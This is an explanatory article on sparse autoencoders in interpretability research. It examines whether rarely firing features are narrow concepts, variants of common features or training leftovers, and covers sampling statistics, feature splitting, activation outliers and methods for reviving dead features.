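# Rarely Active Features in Sparse Autoencoders, and Whether They Are Variants of Common Ones

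## What a rarely active feature is and what might explain it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network into simpler parts. It learns a dictionary of directions, often thousands and sometimes millions of them. Most papers call these directions features, and some call them latents. A useful feature activates on one recognisable thing in the input, such as text in Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and is inactive otherwise.

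Some features activate so rarely that a researcher can run a million tokens (words or pieces of words) through a language model and see a given one activate once or never. Such a feature may track something rare, be a slight variant of a more active feature, or have no function. Which explanation is right affects how many concepts we should think a large dictionary contains, and how much we should trust a feature with only a handful of examples.

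### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

At each layer, a language model turns every token into a vector of numbers, called its activation. According to the superposition hypothesis, the starting point of *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, and each concept has its own direction. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that these directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. The concepts therefore interfere with one another, and the interference stays manageable only because few concepts are present at once.

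An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions from the activations alone. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer language model whose activations had 512 dimensions, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. For an activation $x$, their SAE computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset $b_d$, projects the result onto each feature's encoder direction (a row of $W_e$) and adds a bias. The activation function, ReLU, then sets every negative value to zero. This gives $f$, a list with one activation per feature, most of them zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder. It multiplies each feature's decoder direction (a column of $W_d$, with length 1) by that feature's activation, then adds up the results and the offset to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

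The encoder direction determines when a feature fires, and the decoder direction is what the feature contributes when it does. The two directions can differ. Bricken and colleagues describe three features that fire on different kinds of base64 text (data written out as letters and digits). The features have similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions differ more, which helps distinguish the three kinds of text.

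Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower a loss with two terms, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared error falls as reconstruction improves. The L1 penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every unit of activation, which keeps most features at zero. Suppose the part of $x$ that the other features leave unexplained has length $a$ along one feature's decoder direction. If the feature activates with strength $f$, the loss along that direction is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The best activation is therefore $\lambda/2$ less than the true length, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$.

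Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a design that avoids this shrinkage. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}))$$

The loss is then the squared error alone, and L0, the average number of features active on one input, equals $k$ by construction. An L1 penalty discourages a feature from activating unless it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. Under TopK, a feature that responds positively to an input still contributes nothing if $k$ others respond more strongly.

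Neither loss refers to concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the usual objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is different from recovering a specified underlying structure. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, add that the number of features is fixed from the start, while nothing limits how similar two features may be. For this reason, they keep the word "feature" for the unit in the SAE. Under their working definition, a feature is human-interpretable only if it fires reliably when a concept is in the input and changing it changes the corresponding concept in the output. A rarely active feature can fail either test, and both tests are hard to run with so few firings.

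### Firing frequency

The firing frequency of a feature, also called its density, is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. The average frequency over a dictionary is L0 (the mean number of features active on a token) divided by the number of features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so the average frequency was below 3 in 10,000 for the smallest dictionary and below 9 in a million for the largest. When a dictionary grows and L0 stays about the same, the average feature has to become rarer, so rarity by itself is not a sign that something went wrong.

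Frequencies also vary widely within one dictionary. The features of Bricken and colleagues typically fired on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. An ordinary histogram would put nearly all of them in the bar next to zero, so researchers plot frequency on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. One histogram that Bricken and colleagues discuss has two humps, one around $10^{-5}$ and another around $10^{-7}$. They suspected that the second, a cluster of very rare features, was an artifact of training.

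A feature that never fires can't appear on a histogram of log firing frequency, because zero has no logarithm, so it must be counted separately. A feature that fires exactly once in a sample of $N$ tokens appears at $1/N$, so the histogram's left edge depends on the sample size.

### What silence in a sample can show

Researchers label a feature "dead" when it does not fire in their sample, so the label depends on the sample as well as the feature. If a feature's true frequency is $p$, the chance that it never fires in $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N$, which is very nearly $e^{-pN}$. When $p$ is one in a million, a sample of 500,000 tokens has 0.5 expected firings and a 61% chance of containing none, so a researcher with that sample would probably call a working feature dead. In 10 million tokens, the same feature has 10 expected firings, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000.

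The same formula gives an upper bound on the frequency of a feature that does not fire in a sample of $N$ tokens. Setting $e^{-pN}$ equal to 0.05 gives $pN \approx 3$, so the feature's frequency is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. No finite sample can bring this bound to zero.

| Tokens in the sample | Where the figure comes from | Expected firings at one in a million | Chance of seeing none | Upper bound if silent |
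|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Riggs, 2023 | 0.5 | 61% | 6 in a million |
| 3.1 million | a Neuronpedia page | 3.1 | 4% | 1 in a million |
| 10 million | Templeton and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | 10 | under 0.01% | 0.3 in a million |
| 102 million | Bricken and colleagues | 102 | practically zero | 0.03 in a million |

The shortest sample in the table, 500,000 tokens, comes from Logan Riggs's July 2023 work, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. Riggs trained dictionaries on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and sorted the features of one by maximum cosine similarity, which measures how closely each feature resembles its best match in a separately trained dictionary. He then ran the 500,000 tokens to see what activated the features. He could not examine most of the poorly matched ones because they were "dead", meaning they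 had fewer than 10 activations, and usually none.

A cutoff of fewer than 10 firings in 500,000 tokens can classify features that still fire as dead. A feature with a true frequency of one in 100,000, at the upper hump of the histogram described above, would have 5 expected firings and fall under the cutoff 97% of the time. But it would show no firings at all in fewer than 1% of samples. Since Riggs's features usually had none, most of them were probably rarer than that or never fired at all. He later added that dictionaries he had trained on more data contained more poorly matched features that did seem meaningful. Because those were different dictionaries, the update doesn't show that the features he had set aside were meaningful, but it does weaken the inference that poorly matched features are meaningless.

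Later work used longer samples, but the rules still varied. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same threshold. Bricken and colleagues looked for features that had not fired in 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activations each (about 102 million activations), although the weights kept changing during that window. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used the last pass through the training data, so the length of its sample depended on the size of the dataset.

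Roughly 2% of the features in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary were dead under the 10-million-token rule, as were 35% in the middle one and 65%, or some 22 million, in the largest. A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of being counted as dead, and one that fires once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance. The features counted as dead may therefore include working detectors of very rare things, but we can't tell how many from the count alone.

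Sampling cannot explain all silent features. Under the same rule, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead in trials without countermeasures. Only 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million features after they changed the initialisation and added a loss term that gives silent features a training signal. If most silent features were silent only because the sample lacked text that activates them, we would not expect changes to training to make so large a difference.

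Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, built the sample size into their theory. They predict the share of features that ReLU silences before training has begun as

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $N$ is the number of inputs in the test and $\gamma$ measures how large the average activation is compared with the variation around it. With $\gamma = 5$, the formula gives about 20% dead features on 100,000 inputs and about 15% on 10 million. The SAE is the same in both cases. A quarter of the apparent deaths disappear because the longer test contains more extreme inputs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, reports a similar ambiguity in trained SAEs: some features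 that its training procedure counted as dead did fire now and then, at intervals far longer than the window used to declare them dead.

All of these figures are calculated as if tokens were independent draws, but text about a rare subject comes in clumps. Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting features, lists a sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each for one feature of the model Llama 3.1 8B. If a feature fires ten times in every prompt about some obscure topic, and one prompt in 100,000 is about that topic, the feature fires on 0.8 tokens in a million. The formula for independent tokens then gives a 9% chance of seeing no firings in a sample of this size, but the chance that none of the prompts is about the topic is 78%. For features that respond to topics, the number of separate documents is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of tokens.

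### Cosine similarity and its chance level

Whether a rare feature repeats a common one is partly a question about directions, and the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors, regardless of their lengths. Interpreting a value requires knowing what unrelated directions would give. For two random directions in $d$ dimensions, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. If we rotate the coordinate system so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other, a random vector of length 1. That coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each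 averages $1/d$, so the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.044 in the 512 dimensions of Bricken and colleagues' model, and 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. In either space, a cosine of 0.3 between two features is far higher than chance would produce for a single pair.

Searching for the nearest neighbour raises the similarity expected by chance. In 512 dimensions, the closest match to a random direction among 4,096 other random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.16, because there are so many candidates. The $1/\sqrt{d}$ formula also assumes that directions spread evenly over the whole space. Real activations often do not. Simon and colleagues found layers, mostly in models of proteins and genomes, in which a small number of directions carry most of the variation. Features that reconstruct such a layer have fewer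 directions to share, so two unrelated features can easily be more similar than the formula suggests.

### Three explanations and their predictions

One explanation for a rarely active feature is that it tracks a narrow concept that is rare in the data and that none of the more active features represent. Bricken and colleagues hypothesised that language models contain a great many features over a wide range of frequencies, and that the rarer ones are harder for an SAE to discover because they appear less often in its training data. If this is right, a wider dictionary and more training data should keep revealing new and rarer concepts.

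A rare feature may instead be a variant of a more active one, with mostly the same direction and meaning, that fires in a narrower context or supplies a small correction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) claims that many features in wide dictionaries are only more selective versions of existing ones. In its example, a feature for numerical quantities stops firing on dates and percentages once the dictionary has specialised features for them. The paper presents this as background, drawing on earlier studies, so the claim is more a statement of the hypothesis than a test of it.

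The remaining possibility is that the feature is left over from training. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed that the very rare features in its earlier dictionaries had never learned a useful decoder direction. On this account, such a feature increases the loss when it fires, so training adjusts its weights to make it fire less, and the few activations that remain are accidental. Anthropic offered the idea as a preliminary note and asked readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting.

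The explanations lead to different expectations for the measurements that researchers can make on a feature:

| | Narrow concept | Variant | Training leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction | Picks out something that no more active feature detects | Close to that of a more active feature, with a tilt that narrows it | Unrelated to any content; may resemble that of other leftovers |
| Decoder direction | Not close to that of any more active feature | Close to that of a more active feature | No closer to other features than chance |
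| Triggering inputs | Share a property that a person can describe | Fall within the subject of the more active feature | Share nothing recognisable |
| Retraining from another random seed | Returns, if the dictionary is wide enough and the data contain enough examples | The common direction returns; the exact subdivision may not | The decoder direction does not return |
| Removal | Reconstruction suffers on the triggering inputs, and no other feature makes up for it | Little changes, if the more active feature also fires there | No harm, perhaps a slight gain |

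These are tendencies, and several of them can't distinguish all three explanations. A decoder direction unlike any other counts against a variant, but it fits a narrow concept and a leftover equally well. If a feature doesn't reappear when the autoencoder is retrained, that fits a leftover, but a real concept with 50 examples in the training data could also be missed in a second run by chance. The inputs that activate the feature are the most direct way to tell a concept from an accident, but they are also the scarcest evidence. If a feature fires once per million tokens, collecting 20 examples takes about 20 million tokens.

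A large effect from removing a feature is weaker evidence that it represents a separate, narrow concept when a related, more active feature doesn't fire on the same input. In the example of dates and percentages, the broad feature for quantities no longer fires on dates, and much of the date feature's direction repeats the broad feature's. Switching off the date feature therefore removes the SAE's whole representation of quantity on those inputs, including the part that the broad feature used to supply.

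The difference between a variant and a narrow concept is also a matter of degree. Suppose a rare feature's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.8 with that of a common one. Then 64% of its squared length ($0.8^2$) lies along the common direction and 36% is orthogonal to it. The 36% could be a correction for one kind of context, or it could be the dictionary's only representation of some rare fact, and the cosine can't be used to tell which.

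Rare features in the same dictionary can have different explanations. A single training run can produce some features that represent rare concepts, some that each cover part of a common concept, and some that have no function. The proportions can change with the cutoff for "rarely active", since features that fire once in 100,000 tokens may have different origins from those that fire once in 10 million. If a sample of rare features contains mostly ones with no function, that is evidence about that SAE and that range of frequencies, and the same dictionary can still contain features for rare concepts at slightly higher frequencies.

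## How training produces features that rarely fire

An SAE starts with random weights, so at first no feature represents a concept. Training processes activations in batches and, after each batch, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. How often a feature fires after training depends largely on how many updates it received and which ones.

### What a feature learns when it fires

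Let $w_i$ and $b_i$ be the encoder direction and bias of feature $i$, $v_i$ its decoder direction, and $r = x - \hat{x}$ the residual, the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. With an L1 penalty and a learning rate of $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the weights of a firing feature by

$$\Delta v_i = 2\eta f_i\, r, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,(2\,r\cdot v_i - \lambda)(x - b_d), \qquad \Delta b_i = \eta\,(2\,r\cdot v_i - \lambda)$$

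The decoder direction moves towards the residual by an amount proportional to the feature's activation, and training then rescales it to length 1. The encoder's update depends on $r \cdot v_i$, the part of the residual that lies along the decoder direction. If this is more than $\lambda/2$, the feature will fire more strongly on similar inputs, and if it is less, more weakly.

All three changes are zero on inputs where the feature does not fire. The decoder's change is multiplied by $f_i$, which is zero, and ReLU is flat below zero, so a small change to the encoder would not affect the output. Training therefore changes a feature only through inputs on which it already fires.

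Suppose a feature's decoder direction is unrelated to what the other features leave unexplained. Whatever it adds to the reconstruction is error, so $r \cdot v_i$ averages $-f_i$, and the bias changes by $-\eta(2f_i + \lambda)$ on average. The squared-error term shrinks as the activations weaken, but the L1 term stays constant until the feature stops firing and the updates stop. The feature's score (its value before ReLU) is then slightly below zero on the inputs it used to respond to, and an unusual input can still raise it above zero. Anthropic's explanation of the very rare features in its early dictionaries relies on this process.

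A feature can avoid going silent if its decoder direction becomes useful soon enough. If the inputs on which it fires share a component that the autoencoder does not yet reconstruct, successive updates turn the decoder direction towards that component; otherwise, the updates mostly cancel. These updates shrink as the feature's activation $f_i$ shrinks, but the sparsity penalty's push towards zero does not, so a feature that fires weakly tends to go silent before its decoder direction has moved far.

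The starting weights matter for the same reason. Gao and colleagues begin with each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. A feature then fires on inputs that already contain its decoder direction, so $r \cdot v_i$ tends to be positive early in training and the feature grows. This initialisation and an auxiliary loss together account for most of their reduction in dead features.

The TopK design has no L1 penalty, but its features can also stop firing. Minimizing the squared error still weakens a useless feature, and once the feature no longer ranks among the $k$ strongest on any input, the main loss stops changing its encoder and decoder directions.

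### How few updates a rare feature receives

A feature that fires once in a million tokens gets an update about once every 244 batches of 4,096 tokens. One that fires once in a thousand tokens gets about four contributions in every batch. Over a whole run, a one-in-a-million feature would be trained on about 410 firings in the standard runs of Simon and colleagues, which used about 410 million tokens, and on 40,000 in the largest run of Gao and colleagues, which used 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.

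Under plain gradient descent, a feature that fires on one token in a million learns a thousand times more slowly than one that fires on one token in a thousand. Adam, the optimiser that Gao and colleagues use, narrows the gap because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. With their usual batches of 131,072 tokens, the rare feature would learn about a third as fast as the common one if every firing produced the same gradient.

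Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove that a different learning rule removes this dependence on frequency. For rare features, their rule approximately divides each update by the feature's expected firing frequency, which gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. On synthetic data with known features, their model, BeFOND, found rare features with few misses or false alarms, and it needed fewer samples than standard SAEs or versions of BeFOND that used ordinary gradients. The comparison with those versions suggests that slow learning is one reason standard training misses rare concepts.

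BeFOND's results on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, are less informative about very rare features. In a test of how well single features detect labelled concepts, BeFOND, with 524,000 features and about 6 million training tokens, matched published SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens. But a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would have appeared only about six times in BeFOND's training data, so the match probably reflects more common concepts.

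Wider dictionaries make the shortage worse. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens their GPT-4 SAEs needed to converge grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. If $k$ stays fixed, the average number of firings per feature over a run then falls as $n^{-0.35}$, so the average feature in a dictionary 16 times wider fires 38% as many times. Gao and colleagues note that the trend can't continue indefinitely, since the training signal per feature would approach zero. Templeton and colleagues saw a similar trend on Claude 3 Sonnet. As the computing budget increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

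Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which a feature that fires rarely gets few updates, stays less useful than others, and fires even less. He fitted a Zipf curve, in which frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank, to the features of SAEs released by Gao and colleagues. The curve fit closely at most ranks but clearly less well beyond about rank 20,000, where he suggests the features are underused. He calls a feature "dying" if it is among the rarest quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts.

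However, a shortfall against a fitted curve is weak evidence that features are underused. Gao and colleagues describe the distribution of log firing frequency in their SAEs as roughly bell-shaped. Such a distribution drops below a Zipf curve at the rare end even if every feature works as well as it could.

### Why spare width favours variants

Few updates and an unhelpful decoder direction can explain features with no function. Variants come about differently, because they lower the loss.

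Suppose a concept has direction $u$, of length 1, and appears as $u + \delta$ in one context and $u - \delta$ in another, where $\delta$ is at right angles to $u$ and has length $d$. A single feature along $u$ leaves a squared error of $d^2$ in both contexts. Two features, one for each context, leave none. Only one of them fires at a time, so L0 is the same as before. The cosine similarity between the two is

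$$\frac{(u+\delta)\cdot(u-\delta)}{\|u+\delta\|\,\|u-\delta\|} = \frac{1-d^2}{1+d^2}$$

which is 0.83 at $d = 0.3$ and 0.6 at $d = 0.5$. Each variant has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+d^2}$ with $u$ itself, or 0.96 and 0.89. Two features can thus be moderately similar to each other and both very close to the concept they share.

An L1 penalty does not prevent the split. The two variants need slightly larger activations because $u + \delta$ is longer than $u$, and this adds $\lambda(\sqrt{1+d^2} - 1)$ to the loss. The split still lowers the total loss as long as $\lambda < 1 + \sqrt{1+d^2}$. A single feature along $u$ would fire only if $\lambda < 2$, so whenever the penalty is low enough for the concept to have a feature, two variants give a lower loss than a single feature.

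The SAE could also remove the error by keeping the feature along $u$ and adding small correcting features along $\delta$ and $-\delta$. But two features would then fire on each input, and their total activation would be $1 + d$, which is more than $\sqrt{1+d^2}$. The pressure for sparsity therefore favours complete variants, each repeating the shared direction, over a common feature plus a correction.

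If one context is much rarer than the other, one of the variants will rarely fire. Suppose the common feature points along $u + \delta$. On inputs from the rare context, it leaves an error of $4d^2/(1+d^2)$, which is 0.33 at $d = 0.3$. A feature for a new concept of length 1 would remove an error of 1 each time it fired. So a variant lowers the average loss as much as the new concept's feature does if the variant's context is about three times as common as the concept.

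Splitting a common concept can reduce the loss more than learning a rare one. For example, splitting a concept that occurs once in a thousand tokens into two equally common variants with $d = 0.3$ reduces the loss by $0.09/1000$ per token. A new concept of length 1 would have to occur 9 times in 100,000 tokens to reduce it as much. Many of the rarely active features in large dictionaries fire far less often than that. A large enough dictionary can represent both, but common concepts can be split in many ways, and these splits can use up a lot of width before learning the rarest concepts reduces the loss more than another split would.

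The trade-off continues when a concept varies smoothly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers data that lie on a circle and shows SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features covering it with ever narrower arcs, each time with slightly lower loss. If exactly one feature fires at each point, the geometry gives the following figures:

| Features on the circle | Share of inputs per feature | Cosine between neighbours | Squared error left |
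|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 4 | 0 | 18% |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 0.71 | 5% |
| 24 | 1 in 24 | 0.97 | 0.6% |

A 25th feature would reduce the error by only about 0.045% of the squared length. But if one token in a hundred had an activation with a point on this circle, the 25th feature would reduce the total error as much as a feature for a new concept that occurs four or five times in a million tokens. The paper says only that such tiling may come at the expense of rarer features. By this estimate, it could do so at the frequencies where rarely active features are found.

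An exact duplicate does not reduce the loss the way a near-copy that differs by some useful $\delta$ can. Under an L1 penalty, two features with the same direction can split one activation between them without changing the error or the penalty. Under TopK, a duplicate that fires alongside the original takes up one of the $k$ places and contributes nothing new.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

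Feature splitting is the $u \pm \delta$ example on a larger scale. As the dictionary grows, several narrower features replace a broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example in which separate features for commas, full stops and question marks replace a feature for punctuation. No feature then represents punctuation in general, although that may be the category the language model uses.

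In feature absorption, the broad feature survives but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose a narrow concept occurs only together with a broad one, as a date always involves a number, and their directions $c$ and $u$ are perpendicular unit vectors. If each concept has its own feature, two features fire on the narrow inputs, with a total activation of 2. If a single feature points along $u + c$ and the broad feature does not fire, the activation is only 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, so the second is better only because it is sparser.

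For the broad feature not to fire on $u + c$, its encoder direction has to tilt away from $c$, by at least 45 degrees if there is no negative bias. The decoder direction can remain $u$.

Absorption can make the feature for a rare concept look like a variant of a common feature. Here, the absorbing feature has a cosine of 0.71 with the broad one, but it may be the only feature in the dictionary that detects $c$.

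Sparsity also favours features for combinations of concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature for red triangles in place of separate ones for red and for triangles. With ten colours and ten shapes, all equally common, 20 separate features would each fire on a tenth of the objects, two per object. A hundred combined features would each fire on a hundredth of the objects, one per object, so each would be ten times rarer even though the underlying concepts would be the same. The features for "red triangle" and "red square" would have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

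If the sparsity pressure causes these effects, a loss that protects broad features should reduce them. Matryoshka SAEs use such a loss, computed on several reconstructions from nested parts of the dictionary, so the first features have to reconstruct the input without the later ones. According to the same paper, Matryoshka SAEs show substantially less splitting, absorption and composition on Gemma-2-2B than other designs.

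### Features that are silent from the start

All of this assumes that a feature fires at least occasionally at the start of training. Simon and colleagues found that in some models most features don't. They trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on language, vision, protein and genome models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure.

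They trace the difference to activation outliers, by which they mean dimensions whose average value is large compared with how much it varies between inputs. If $\mu$ is the average activation, a feature's score at the start of training, when the biases are zero, has two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The term $w_i \cdot \mu$ is the same for every input. In the paper's example, one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A feature with an encoder weight of +0.01 on the large dimension gets 10 added to its score and fires on every input. A feature with a weight of −0.01 never fires. Only features with almost no weight on that dimension respond to the content of the input.

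Their measure of outlier severity is $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. Their formula for the features that ReLU silences, $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows, since about half of all random directions point away from the mean. Under TopK, a feature also has to rank among the $k$ strongest of $n$ features on at least one input, and the predicted share of dead features is

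$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, this approaches 99.2%. For AlphaFold3, where $\gamma$ is about 15, it gives 98%, which is what Simon and colleagues measured at the start of training.

Tests of the theory covered 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation (Spearman's) between $\gamma$ and the share of dead features at initialisation was 0.89 under TopK and 0.82 for ReLU alone. These figures depend on rescaling every token's activation to the same size before computing $\gamma$. Without that step, the correlation within one vision model, DINOv3-7B, was −0.61. The rescaling is reasonable because the size of a token's activation does not affect which features rank highest on it. The ReLU formula predicts too many dead features in layers where extreme values are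 more common than in a normal distribution.

The same theory implies that outliers produce rarely active features as well as dead ones. Some features have a constant term so negative that only the most extreme inputs activate them. With $\gamma = 5$, about 5% of features under ReLU would fire on between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million inputs at the start of training. Their rarity would not reflect the rarity of any concept, because their directions are still random at that point.

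Dead features recover slowly during training. In experiments on synthetic data, features that had ranked too low for TopK to select them recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the active features learned the mean and their activations shrank. Features whose scores had been negative on every input recovered only as the SAE's bias came to match $\mu$. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, those features stayed dead. At $\gamma = 20$, the bias had moved about 90% of the way to $\mu$ after 2 million steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, it had moved 50 to 70% of the way, and 75 to 90% of the features were still dead.

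Subtracting the mean in advance, or equivalently setting the initial bias to it, avoids the problem. This mean-centering reduced the share of features dead at initialisation from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, a protein model. Among the layers chosen to represent each model, it failed only on the one from the genome model Evo1, where 73% of features remained dead at initialisation. In that layer, 4 of the 4,096 principal directions account for 99% of the variation, and only features aligned with those can rank highly. Rescaling the data so that all directions vary equally reduced the dead share to zero.

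For most language models in the study, $\gamma$ was low and centering changed little, so outliers are unlikely to explain most of their rarely active features. Many features can still die when outlier severity is low. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead features without countermeasures, also on GPT-2 small, but with 2 million features instead of Simon and colleagues' 8,192. With $k = 32$ and 2 million features, $t_k$ is about 4.2 instead of 2.4, so a feature needs a much higher score to be among the $k$ strongest.

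### What revived features learn

Under the 10-million-token rule, the dead shares in the largest dictionaries of 2024 translate into the following numbers of living features.

| Model | Features | Dead | Living features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
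| GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

The GPT-4 dictionary had more living features than the Claude dictionary twice its size. The language models and SAE designs also differed, so the table can't show how much of this was due to the method for reviving features. To understand what rare features are, we also need to know whether a revived feature represents a new concept or becomes a variant of an existing feature.

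Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues introduced, periodically resets the weights of dead features to point towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Such an input may contain a concept that no feature represents, or a common concept in an unusual context, like $u - \delta$ in the earlier example. A feature that points at $u - \delta$ starts with a cosine of 0.83 to the common feature when $d = 0.3$. New concepts leave larger errors, but unusual contexts of common concepts may be more numerous, so resampling can produce both features for new concepts and variants of common features.

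Two other methods train dead features directly on the residual. Anthropic's "ghost gradients" compute a reconstruction from the dead features and pass its error back to them. The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, AuxK, is similar. It takes the dead features with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and measures how well they reconstruct what the active features missed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

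Here $\hat{e}$ is the dead features' reconstruction, and the term enters the total loss with a weight of about 1/32. If the active features already reconstruct a concept fully, the residual contains nothing along that concept's direction, so a dead feature that copied the direction would not reduce the loss. In principle, this steers revived features towards new concepts or corrections such as $\delta$.

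But the residual can also contain concepts that already have features. Under an L1 penalty, every active feature's activation is too small by $\lambda/2$, so a little of each concept remains in the residual, and a dead feature can be revived in that direction. If the revived feature were an exact copy, $r \cdot v_i$ would equal $\lambda/2$ and the encoder's update, $\eta(2\,r \cdot v_i - \lambda)$, would be zero, so training would neither strengthen nor remove the copy. TopK avoids this shrinkage, but if an input involves more than $k$ concepts, some of their features will not fire, and the residual will contain directions that the dictionary already has.

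AuxK also affects which feature frequencies appear in the finished dictionary. A feature starts to receive the auxiliary updates after 10 million tokens without firing, so Gao and colleagues describe $10^{-7}$ as "in some sense the minimum density", though they note that the term's low weight may allow lower values. The updates can also reach working features. A detector of something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually be inactive for 10 million tokens, and AuxK would then train it to reconstruct unrelated residuals. Simon and colleagues used a much shorter window of 256,000 examples, under which even a feature that fires on one example in a million would count as dead about 77% of the time.

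Simon and colleagues found that AuxK can't revive every kind of dead feature. AuxK applies ReLU to the scores, so a feature whose score is negative on every input still gets no gradient. The method mainly keeps the scores of features that miss the TopK cutoff from falling below zero. On one layer of ESM3, it reduced the share of dead features from about 75% to 25%, while mean-centering brought it close to zero.

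On language models, AuxK removes nearly all dead features at moderate widths. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that when a standard SAE was trained without it on three layers of Qwen3-8B, between 61% and 83% of the 16,384 features were dead. With AuxK, almost none were dead, even in a dictionary four times as wide. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which uses a version of the same loss, reports at most 3 dead features out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint. It adds that the auxiliary gradients change the SAE's shared bias, which can affect the scores of all the other features. *Aligned Training* (2026) brings the dead share close to zero by constraining the weights so that features do not die, rather than by reviving dead ones. In its experiments, about 20% of features were dead in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features.

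We can't tell from a low dead count what the additional features represent. *Size Doesn't Matter* provides indirect evidence. On Gemma-2-2B, without an auxiliary loss, an encoder that scores inputs by angle rather than size reduced the share of dead features from 54–69% to at most 0.1%. The number of live features more than doubled, but the share of variance that the SAE explained rose by only 3.9 to 6.7%. This small rise is equally consistent with many variants that each make a small correction and with many rare concepts, since a feature that seldom fires can't explain much of the total variance.

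Simon and colleagues come closer to a direct test because they checked features against known biological concepts. In dictionaries of 8,192 features on ESM3, mean-centering raised the number of concepts with a matching feature from 73 to 127, out of 187. At least some of the features that centering keeps alive therefore represent something the dictionary would otherwise lack. But centering probably kept several thousand features alive, while the number of matched concepts rose by only 54. The other features may track concepts that are not on the list, or they may be variants of common ones. Widening the centered dictionary from 2,048 to 8,192 features added only 27 concepts, which could have the same two explanations.

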